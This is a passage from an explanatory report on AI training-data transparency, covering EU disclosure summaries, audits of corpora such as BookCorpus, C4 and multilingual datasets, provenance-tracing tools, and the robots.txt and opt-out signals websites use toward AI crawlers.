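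By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them. It thought another 20 were missing. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

The faults the lab found affect the facts a writer would need. Most providers named Common Crawl without specifying the snapshots, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. The lab found no provider that listed the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires such a list. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them. Others used phrases such as "may use", so readers couldn't tell whether a company had filtered out illegal content. Several summaries were hard to find;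 OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

The AI Accountability Lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries by early December 2026, with 64 graded and 16 under evaluation. Of the graded summaries, 46 have a C-range grade for transparency, 15 have an A or B, and three have a D. For usefulness, 27 have a D or F. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have a D+ for usefulness. The six summaries with an A for transparency all come from European developers, including the Swiss AI Initiative, Pleias and Aleph Alpha.

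The lab lists another 46 models as missing summaries, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini models. This number could be too high because the Commission lets one summary serve several models if the content would be identical. Google publishes single documents for whole families, so some of the gaps may be disagreements about what a summary covers. The number could also be too low because none of the lab's lists include models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two large Chinese developers, although the lab complained in August that nearly all Chinese providers had published nothing. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries.

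These results depend heavily on the measure. IBM received full marks for its data disclosures in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the Dublin list has four of its newer Granite models among those without a summary. The index gives credit for information wherever a company publishes it, while the EU requires a particular document for each model or group of models. A company can therefore be open about its data without having written the required summary.

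The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. At about that time, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported that the Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. The AI Accountability Lab says the Office is now investigating whether the summaries comply.

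### Whether disclosure helps

An accurate, timely summary could still do nothing for the people whose text a model was trained on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure laws have three gaps: between their goals and the information they require, between those requirements and their enforcement, and between publication and changes in developers' practices.

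They explain the gap in specification by sorting disclosures into levels. The least revealing level describes a dataset and how the developer obtained it. The next level, membership access, lets someone submit a document and learn whether the training data includes it. The last two levels give access to part of the data and to all of it. The EU and California require descriptions, but an author deciding whether to sue needs at least membership access to learn whether a developer used a particular book.

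This gap is deliberate in the EU's case. One stated purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, yet the European Commission decided that details of specific works would go beyond what the Act means by a "summary". It presumably expects copyright holders to start from the summary and get the rest through a court or a private request. That is reasonable if the summary is specific enough to start from, but the Dublin findings suggest it usually isn't.

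Enforcement is difficult because outsiders can hardly check what a developer publishes. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing it, so failing to find the book's text in its output doesn't show that the book wasn't used. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether the developer obtained anyone's consent or paid its data workers what it claims. Shen and colleagues also point out that it is easier to test whether a developer used the datasets it lists than whether the list is complete, because a tester has to know what to look for. The AI Office can demand information from the developer, but it doesn't plan to check whether a model was trained on specific works.

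Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with nutrition labels and cite earlier research on mandatory disclosures. According to that research, most people find such information hard to understand and not useful, and companies can gain a reputation for openness without changing their behaviour. The Dublin assessments measure what developers publish, so they can't show whether disclosure led any of them to choose different data.

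Defenders of disclosure answer that the law serves more people than the few authors who might sue. The Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control almost all information about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws weaken this control and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also supports California in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The Commission adds that its summaries could, for example, help a hospital that builds on a general model check which languages the training data covers, or help a company find out whether a competitor had trained on its model's output.

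Disclosures can be useful even if few people read them. Few shoppers study a company's accounts, but auditors, journalists and regulators do, and others benefit from what they find. Training summaries already have such readers. Without the Commission's published template, which has a field for crawled domains, the Dublin researchers could not have shown that providers had left those domains out.

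The law has also changed what companies publish. In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from six of the best-known developers, but by December they had found some from all six. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty to publish, which had applied to new models since August 2025. Much smaller teams had published summaries by January, which makes it less likely that the six developers simply needed time to prepare.

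The case for disclosure is good in principle, and its weakness is mostly in what developers have to reveal. The most valuable disclosures are details that others can look up, such as a snapshot number, a crawler's name or a domain, rather than phrases like "publicly available data", which nobody can check.

Membership access would help individual writers most, and BigCode's search tool for The Stack shows that it can work. The developer of a closed model could offer a similar search without releasing its corpus. Some answers would be unreliable, since a search for the gardener's blog might miss a copy of the blight post on another website. But the gardener would still learn more from an imperfect answer than from the disclosures either law now requires.

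## What audits found inside released corpora

When a corpus is public, outsiders can compare its builders' description of it with the text itself. Such audits have found thousands of repeated books, text labelled as Hawaiian that was in a Ghanaian language, and licences that did not exist. The builders had disclosed some of these problems, but in several cases they probably didn't know about them.

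### How to examine billions of documents

C4 has 365 million documents. Reading them all at one a minute, without stopping, would take almost 700 years, so auditors count, search, classify and read samples, and each method is prone to different errors.

A program can tally simple properties, such as length or web domain, by going through every document in the corpus. Finding duplicates is harder because the program has to compare every text with all the others. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, estimated that this would take more than 800 GB of memory for C4. They instead reduced each text to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and counted matching hashes. Different texts can share a hash by chance, so they repeated the count with different settings, and none of more than seven billion results changed.

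The method's main weakness is that it finds only exact copies. C4 has none, but Elazar and colleagues noticed that certain document lengths were suspiciously common. Some documents of those lengths came from a telephone directory site whose pages were identical except for the number.

Counts also depend on the unit. The New York Times supplies the most pages in C4, while Google Patents supplies the most words.

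Searching requires an index, which records where each word occurs, like the index of a book. An auditor can then retrieve every document that contains a phrase, but has to know what to look for and will miss other spellings. Pattern searches also produce false hits. When Elazar and colleagues checked 100 apparent email addresses from each corpus by hand, 99 from C4 were real, but only 43 from the Pile were.

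Auditors use classifiers to measure qualities such as dialect or toxicity, but these may do badly on text unlike their training examples. People who read the documents can catch these mistakes, though they can read only a tiny sample and often disagree with one another.

### BookCorpus

BookCorpus helped train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT. The researchers who built it at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described it in a short paragraph and six statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet years later in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*.

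By the time Bandy and Vincent audited BookCorpus, its builders had withdrawn it and were telling visitors to download their own from Smashwords, the self-publishing site. Bandy and Vincent got the original files through a security hole in the builders' website and reported the hole. They couldn't be certain that Google had used the same version, but the files' word count of 984,846,357 matched the published count exactly.

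An audit of BookCorpus, based on file names and then file contents, found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 usually reported. Of these, 2,930 appeared between two and five times, often because the same book was in several genre folders. The audit also found 98 empty files. The corpus builders had set a minimum length of 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, which suggests that many books had lost part of their text.

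Romance made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The comparison was new, but the builders had already disclosed the number of romance novels. They had not disclosed the duplicates or the copyright notices. They described the collection as "free books written by yet unpublished authors", but a sentence saying that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears in it 111 times.

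These notices are good evidence that some authors had forbidden what the builders did. A file without a notice can't show what the book's author wanted. The best evidence on that came from a Guardian reporter who asked authors directly. One replied that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

Audits contain mistakes too. Bandy and Vincent estimated that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but they entered 7,815 in the calculation instead of 7,185. The correct result is about 3,210.

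BookCorpus's builders had published no correction by the time of the audit. BookCorpus2, the larger replacement that EleutherAI made for the Pile, predates the audit and also contains duplicates.

### C4 and its word list

C4 was meant to contain natural English, but its builders explained their filters without saying much about the text that passed through them. In 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that the website contributing the most words was Google Patents. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language. The machine-translated share could be smaller, because some applicants supply their own English version. Many older patents are also scans that software had converted to text, with spelling errors and missing words.

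The auditors paid most attention to the word list, which removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of those that had passed the other filters. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. They also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

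The word list had removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English.

The 42% figure now looks less reliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English check texts that the same classifier had picked out. They saw features of the dialect in 45% of the texts classified with 50–60% confidence, but in only 23% of those classified with at least 90% confidence. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Such pages may well be more likely than ordinary writing to contain a blocked word, which would inflate the removal rate.

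The direction of the finding probably holds, though. Deas and colleagues also used a tool that detects grammatical features, such as the omission of "is" in "he at home". All of these features were less common after the word list was applied.

The problem persists in newer corpora. The dialect classifier picked out 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream White English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four pretraining filters and three chatbot filters, and found that they disproportionately flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans. General quality filters cannot replace word lists either, since *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports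 that they leave most toxic text in place.

None of this shows what C4's builders intended beyond their stated aim of removing offensive language. The word list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where blocking too much does little harm. The builders may never have checked what the list removed from web pages.

The audit also couldn't establish how training on C4 affects a model. Near the word "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in C4 were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model trained on C4 showed a bias in the same direction on 294,000 questions comparing ethnic groups. The auditors acknowledged that they had not shown a causal link. Showing one would require changing the text and retraining the model.

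The auditors advised builders to stop using word lists. BigScience later used narrower ones, but the original C4 is still in use.

### Corpora in languages their builders couldn't read

Builders of multilingual corpora usually rely on software to recognise languages. To check the results, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages. The volunteers took up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language collections or language pairs, and marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for sentence pairs, wrongly translated. They could check a sample of good English in two minutes, but a sample in an unfamiliar language could take two hours of research with dictionaries.

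Three of the five datasets contain sentence pairs for training translation software. The other two, OSCAR and mC4 (a multilingual version of C4), contain ordinary pretraining text.

| Dataset | Languages checked | Usable lines, each language counting equally | Usable lines, weighted by size | Languages with under half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (pairs) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (pairs) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
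| WikiMatrix (pairs) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Fifteen of the 205 corpora audited had no usable lines, seven of them in OSCAR. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was in Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, 48 corpora labelled as sign languages contained text in spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish.

The two middle columns show how the builders missed this. English accounts for 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, so a random sample of the corpus looks nearly perfect. The builders had also tested their data mainly on larger languages. Kreutzer and colleagues worry that a long list of supported languages creates a false sense of progress and might lead people to blame the language when a model trained on bad text performs poorly.

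The figures for each language are rough because the auditors deliberately included the smallest collections and many volunteers didn't speak the language they were judging. In a check on CCAligned, such volunteers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable. That is still easily good enough to spot a collection with nothing usable in it. Automatic filtering was less promising, because the better of two language detectors Kreutzer and colleagues tried also threw out most of the good sentences.

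In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), OSCAR's builders set out to fix some of the problems the audit had raised, though they noted that curating a large multilingual corpus by hand remains very expensive.

A language model can now do part of this work. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, tools to count and sample the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. They asked it to look for systematic defects but did not suggest any. Three runs, at under $3 each, produced seven findings. A native speaker then labelled sample documents without knowing where they came from.

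The largest of the audit's seven findings was a farm of machine-generated pages on free web hosting. It made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and in one crawl from early 2023 it reached 38.7% of the documents. The auditor judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 ordinary pages. Six of the findings held up. The exception was a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, where the auditor found only one defective page among 14.

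The farm wasn't hard to find, since the same model also spotted it from the opening lines of 300 random documents, about 16 of which would have come from the farm. FineWeb2's builders had said that they could not test every language and had asked users to check their own. The farm went unnoticed because nobody had yet done so for Slovak. Šuppa and colleagues have released their checks as a program that scans the whole Slovak corpus in under a second, so people can repeat the audit on later versions.

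### Ten corpora compared

Most audits cover one corpus, so a reader can't tell whether a defect is unusual. Elazar and colleagues ran the same sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including C4, the Pile, OSCAR, The Stack and RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model.

About half of RedPajama's 930 million documents had at least one exact copy in the corpus. The share in the Pile was over 60%, but its builders had repeated their preferred sources on purpose and said so. Auditors need such records from the builders to tell deliberate copies from accidental ones.

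Other findings came from looking at extremes, which averages can hide. The Pile contains 7,533 documents with nothing but spaces and line breaks. Nearly 1% of its documents are exactly 8,194 characters long, because they come from generated mathematics exercises cut to that length. The longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama is the multi-volume *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, at 28 million tokens. It got into both through Books3.

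Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for 82 published language model tests. Most were absent, but RedPajama contained more than half the questions from eight tests, including every question from one. A model trained on RedPajama could score well on those tests by memorizing the text.

This audit had the clearest practical effect of any described so far. The Allen Institute was building Dolma at the same time, and its researchers used the findings to remove junk text and fix bugs in their deduplication. It helped that many of the auditors worked at the same institute. Outside auditors usually examine a corpus after its release, when other people have already trained models on it. The most drastic response to outside findings came in 2023, when LAION-5B's makers took the image collection offline.

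### Missing and wrong licences

An audit can also compare a dataset's label with its creators' own statements, as *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did for 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. The datasets were for post-training, so the results don't directly describe pretraining corpora. But they show how unreliable the labels are on the platforms where developers find both kinds of dataset.

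The auditors traced each dataset to its paper and original repository, looking for a licence that covered the data rather than the accompanying code. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. By tracing the sources, the auditors reduced that share to 31%. In their summary, they also describe the platforms' labels as too permissive in 16–29% of cases, but this range includes datasets that had no licence listed on a platform but whose creators had restricted their use.

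Hugging Face listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use, and Mahari and colleagues agreed for 176 of them. They found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and the other 122 were limited to non-commercial or academic use. People uploading datasets had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's. The auditors also treated text generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial, a disputable legal judgement that explains part of the gap.

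Even their corrected labels record only the creators' own terms, which may not cover text copied from elsewhere.

Mahari and colleagues published their corrections in a searchable tool, but poor labelling has persisted. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt (2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Permissive licences usually require anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text and a copyright notice, but Jewitt warns that a permissive label does not guarantee that either is present. Such studies can trace only models whose developers name their data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that developers do this for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

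### From a model's answer back to its training text

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute, takes text a model has written and searches the model's training data for the same words, whereas the audits above start with a corpus. For the institute's OLMo 2 models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, report that this takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

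This speed depends on sorting the corpus in advance. The text from every possible starting point is put in alphabetical order, with only the positions stored, so that looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data. Many of these matches are trivial, so it scores each by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens and keeps the lowest-scoring ones, which tend to be long or unusual. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in testing, would leave 23 passages. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by topic.

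In one example, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction's writer could see from this match that the model had trained on their work. The match doesn't establish that the model took the phrase from there, since a line like that appears in many places. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the model's output.

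OLMoTrace misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. Matches can also fall in the less interesting parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision, though a decision is probably just a few words long.

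Another approach is to train a model to identify its sources. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a tag for each dataset during post-training, and the model then identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. However, the test used only five very different datasets, which is much easier than identifying one of billions of web pages. A small separate classifier also did slightly better.

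Tools that make a corpus easier to search also make the people in it easier to find. For *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Liu and colleagues labelled stories and personal accounts in Dolma and released the passages. They decided that the study needed no ethics review because the writers "could not have an expectation of privacy", but they also warn that their labels could help someone retrieve sensitive personal disclosures. If that risk is real, the writers have an interest in how their words are labelled and released, even though those words were already public.

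OLMoTrace could work for a closed model too, but only if the developer ran it on its own data. Outsiders have to infer the training data from the model's answers, and to find out how often such inferences are right, researchers need models whose training data they already know. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), for example, tests its method on 11 models trained on the Pile or Dolma. The largest has 14 billion parameters, so a good result on these models is only indirect evidence about much larger closed models.

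## What websites permit, and whether crawlers comply

Anyone can read a website's robots.txt file, so researchers can measure what websites ask of AI crawlers even when developers keep their corpora secret. The gardener from the earlier sections might write one like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. The gardener hopes this file will keep the blog out of training but in search, and keep all crawlers out of a folder of drafts.

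If a group of rules names a crawler, the crawler follows that group and ignores the general group at the end, so OAI-SearchBot may fetch the drafts. The gardener didn't name Anthropic's ClaudeBot, ByteDance's Bytespider or Common Crawl's CCBot, so they may fetch every published post. To refuse all training, the gardener would have to keep up with every developer's crawler names, or block all crawlers and disappear from search engines.

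The robots.txt format dates from the 1990s, when websites mainly wanted to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. It covers which pages a crawler may fetch and has no field for how the text may be used afterwards. A site can therefore treat search and training differently only if a company provides separate names for them. OpenAI uses two crawler names, but PPC Land (2026) reports that if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Sites can block the name Google-Extended to limit some uses of their text in Google's generative models without changing what Google's search crawler fetches. Whoever runs the site controls the file, so a forum user has no say in what it permits.

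### How restrictions rose in 2023 and 2024

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) provides the baseline for all later counts. The study draws on C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, three open corpora built on Common Crawl. Its sample combines the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, with 10,000 domains chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. The study used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect each site's robots.txt file and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024.

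"Consent in Crisis" counted text as restricted if its site completely blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of text in the three corpora it studied (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, so some of these sites may have objected earlier but had no AI-specific user agent to block.

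A site that blocked only OpenAI counts as restricted here, and OpenAI was the most common target. Sites barred its crawlers from 25.9% of the text in C4's largest domains, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI products and 4.1% for Meta. Some of the differences are accidental, since 4.5% of websites used robots.txt to block "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but left ClaudeBot free to crawl.

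At least 12.6% of the text was closed to OpenAI's crawlers but open to Common Crawl's. This gap is more serious because any developer can download Common Crawl's archive without visiting the original sites.

None of this changed C4, whose text dates from April 2019. The percentages estimate how much of that text a new crawl would have to leave out if it obeyed the files.

Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, with a margin of error of around 15 percentage points for the full corpus. The two often conflicted. In C4's largest domains, 35.1% of the text came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt restricted nothing. Longpre and colleagues describe these sites as having no robots.txt at all, which seems inconsistent with their finding that nearly all the largest domains have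 one. By their figures, less than a fifth of the text under anti-crawling terms came from sites that also fully blocked one of the listed crawlers.

It isn't obvious whether a site's terms or its robots.txt better reflects what the site wants. Terms can express conditions that robots.txt can't, such as permission for non-commercial use only. But many sites that forbid all crawling in their terms presumably still want Google to list them, so the 45% figure probably overstates how many would object to every crawler.

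### Newer counts

Later counts range from 3% to more than 50%, mostly because they cover different kinds of website.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) covers publishers that use TollBit's tools to monitor and charge AI bots. Zyte, which sells web scraping, covers 11,100 popular landing pages in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled startups backed by the investor Y Combinator and could read the rules of 569 of them on 7 October 2026. They work for a company that measures how visible websites are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

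| Websites | Date | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest domains per corpus (Longpre and colleagues) | 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt | 26.5% |
| Random domains (Longpre and colleagues) | 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt | 3.4% |
| Publishers in the US (TollBit) | Mid-2025 | Block on GPTBot | 52.5% |
| Publishers in Europe (TollBit) | Mid-2025 | Block on GPTBot | 45.8% |
| Publishers in Asia and the Pacific (TollBit) | Mid-2025 | Block on GPTBot | 13.5% |
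| Popular landing pages (Zyte) | 2026 | Block that names an AI crawler | 12.7% |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | Block on a training crawler | 3.2% |

Unlike publishers, who sell what they write, startups mostly publish marketing and documentation that they want people to find. Only three of the 569 startups blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 didn't mention AI crawlers. None of the newer counts uses the 2024 sample, so they can't show whether restrictions kept rising as Longpre and colleagues forecast.

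Zyte reports that another 27.2% of sites block all bots, and concludes that nearly four in ten effectively block AI. The 27.2% figure looks doubtful. A site that blocks all bots disappears from search engines unless it makes exceptions for them, and Mehri and colleagues found no startup that blocked all bots. Zyte may be counting rules that cover only part of a site.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. A crawler that obeys robots.txt will therefore collect a less reliable selection of news than one that ignores it.

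A site may also leave AI crawlers unblocked because its owner fears losing traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### Notices attached to the work itself

Unlike a robots.txt rule, a copyright notice or watermark can stay with an image when it is copied to another site. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* looked for both in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images collected from the web. It found indications of a copyright notice in at least 122 million samples, about 1% of the total, and estimated that 9–13% of the images, more than a billion, have a watermark. Existing watermark detectors missed many of them, so dataset builders could not yet reliably exclude watermarked images.

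The study also checked websites' terms. Among samples from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

A watermark or copyright notice is weaker evidence of refusal than a ban on scraping, because it asserts ownership, and a photographer who adds one may only want credit. But CommonPool's builders had no permission from these owners either, and the marks made it easy to see that someone claimed the work.

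### Whether crawlers obey

To test compliance properly, researchers need to control a site's robots.txt file and see which crawlers visit afterwards. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) did this on their university's websites. They changed the rules in stages and tracked 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file.

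The researchers could test only bots that identify themselves, and those names can be false. Anyone can run a scraper that calls itself GPTBot, and any violations would then be wrongly attributed to OpenAI. A company can also hire another firm to fetch pages with software that looks like an ordinary browser, so that any violations are not attributed to the company. TollBit lists several such firms, including Zyte.

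TollBit's figures suggest that compliance has fallen sharply. It reported that the share of AI bot requests going to pages disallowed by robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 the share was 30%, according to Digiday.

But those figures combine crawlers that collect training text with "page fetchers", which load a single page to answer someone's chatbot question. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by about 15% over the same period, from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, while visits by bots that retrieve pages for answers rose by about 33%. Some companies openly exempt page fetchers from robots.txt. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, complies with the file, on the grounds that a person has requested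 the page. Perplexity takes the same view, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt. TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of how pretraining corpora are collected.

Bytespider is more worrying. Mehri and colleagues class it as a training crawler, though ByteDance publishes no documentation for it. TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 found that it reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. The evidence on other large training crawlers is more favorable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites earlier work in which major AI crawlers generally complied with robots.txt. Disallowed pages probably still enter training corpora mainly by legitimate routes, through archives and copies on other sites.

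### One line for every developer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working since early 2025 on a way for websites to state how others may use their content. Its AI Preferences group nearly finished a draft that year, but members disagreed so strongly in the final review that, according to IETF notes, the group was "back to square one".

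The August 2026 draft of Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* has two categories, train-ai and search. A site that writes "train-ai=n, search=y" refuses training and allows search. If two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies, and a contract can override both. The draft treats silence as expressing no preference and leaves developers to decide how to handle it.

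The group argued mostly about definitions. "Training" covers only models that generate content. "Search" requires a link to the original page and excludes written summaries, but it lets a search company train models on the page if it uses them only for search. In the August draft, neither category therefore covered AI-written answers, which many publishers fear most. A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), lists AI answers as a third use in the proposals under discussion by October. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record a debate about whether a preference should override a site's terms of use, the same conflict that Longpre and colleagues had measured.

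While the group was still arguing, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed a simpler approach in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but replaces the crawler's name with a purpose, such as training, so that one rule covers every company that recognises it. In late October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would recognise such rules.

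This would fix the gardener's biggest problem with the file, though not yet. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement the signal "in the coming months". The companies will also use it differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, the use of web pages to support an answer from its Gemini models. Microsoft will stop honouring two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

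Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that most coverage left out the unfinished standards process. Kelley's draft is still one person's proposal, and compliance is voluntary. The four companies don't include ByteDance, Meta or Common Crawl, and Common Crawl's absence matters most for open corpora.

### Prices and blocks

*terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people expect "to do the work of a licensing system". Publishers and platforms including Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing in September 2025 to add the licensing that robots.txt lacks, and version 1.0 came out that December. A site adds a line to robots.txt that links to machine-readable terms, such as free use with credit or a fee for each crawl. Honest developers can agree to these terms, but the standard doesn't stop a crawler from taking a page without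 paying.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, can block a bot it recognises by refusing to deliver the page. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that newly join its network. It also treats a crawler that serves both search and training as a training crawler. Googlebot serves both, so customers who block training also block Googlebot unless they opt out of the change. This puts pressure on Google to use separate crawlers, but until it does, these customers lose search traffic.

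The gardener's blog has no advertisements, so the default wouldn't cover it. In July, Cloudflare began to replace its charge for each crawl with payments that depend on whether an AI answer used the content. A post used only to train a model would seem to earn nothing under that scheme.

### Europe's list of recognised opt-outs

In the EU, an opt-out from text and data mining can have legal force if the rights holder expresses it appropriately, such as in machine-readable form for online content. It is still unsettled which formats developers have to recognise. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to obey robots.txt, any workable successor from the IETF, and other formats that emerge from an EU process.

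The European Commission consulted on a list of such formats until January 2026 and held a workshop on 2 June. Participants disagreed, and the Commission postponed the second workshop. It was still seeking agreement in July, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Once the Commission has a list, it plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL, a body for technology lawyers.

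Rights holders and technology companies disagree most about whether the opt-out should be attached to the website or to the work. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which is stored inside an image file. An agency's photographs appear on thousands of websites whose robots.txt files it doesn't control, so opting out on its own site protects very little.

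In *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology industry blog, Boniface de Champris argues that metadata can be altered, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it can't reliably show who owns a work. He considers none of the seven formats under discussion suitable, and particularly criticizes TDMRep, which French publishers developed outside a formal standards body. He warns that requiring a patchwork of formats would raise costs for European developers, and would leave the choice to the IETF. He also objects that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops.

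Each side is right about the weaknesses of the other's preferred method. De Champris's alternative would also let developers keep training while they wait for a body that has already missed its own deadlines.

The Commission has paid for a study of a third approach, a registry of opt-outs that identifies works by their content. Software would compute a fingerprint of each registered work, and developers would check their data against the registry before training. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the study found that such technology could recognise content even after people had shared, reformatted or renamed it. It could therefore catch the copy of the blight post on the gardening portal, which the gardener's own robots.txt file can't cover, but the gardener would have to know about the registry and register the post.

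## Personal data: what corpora contain, what models reproduce and what regulators require

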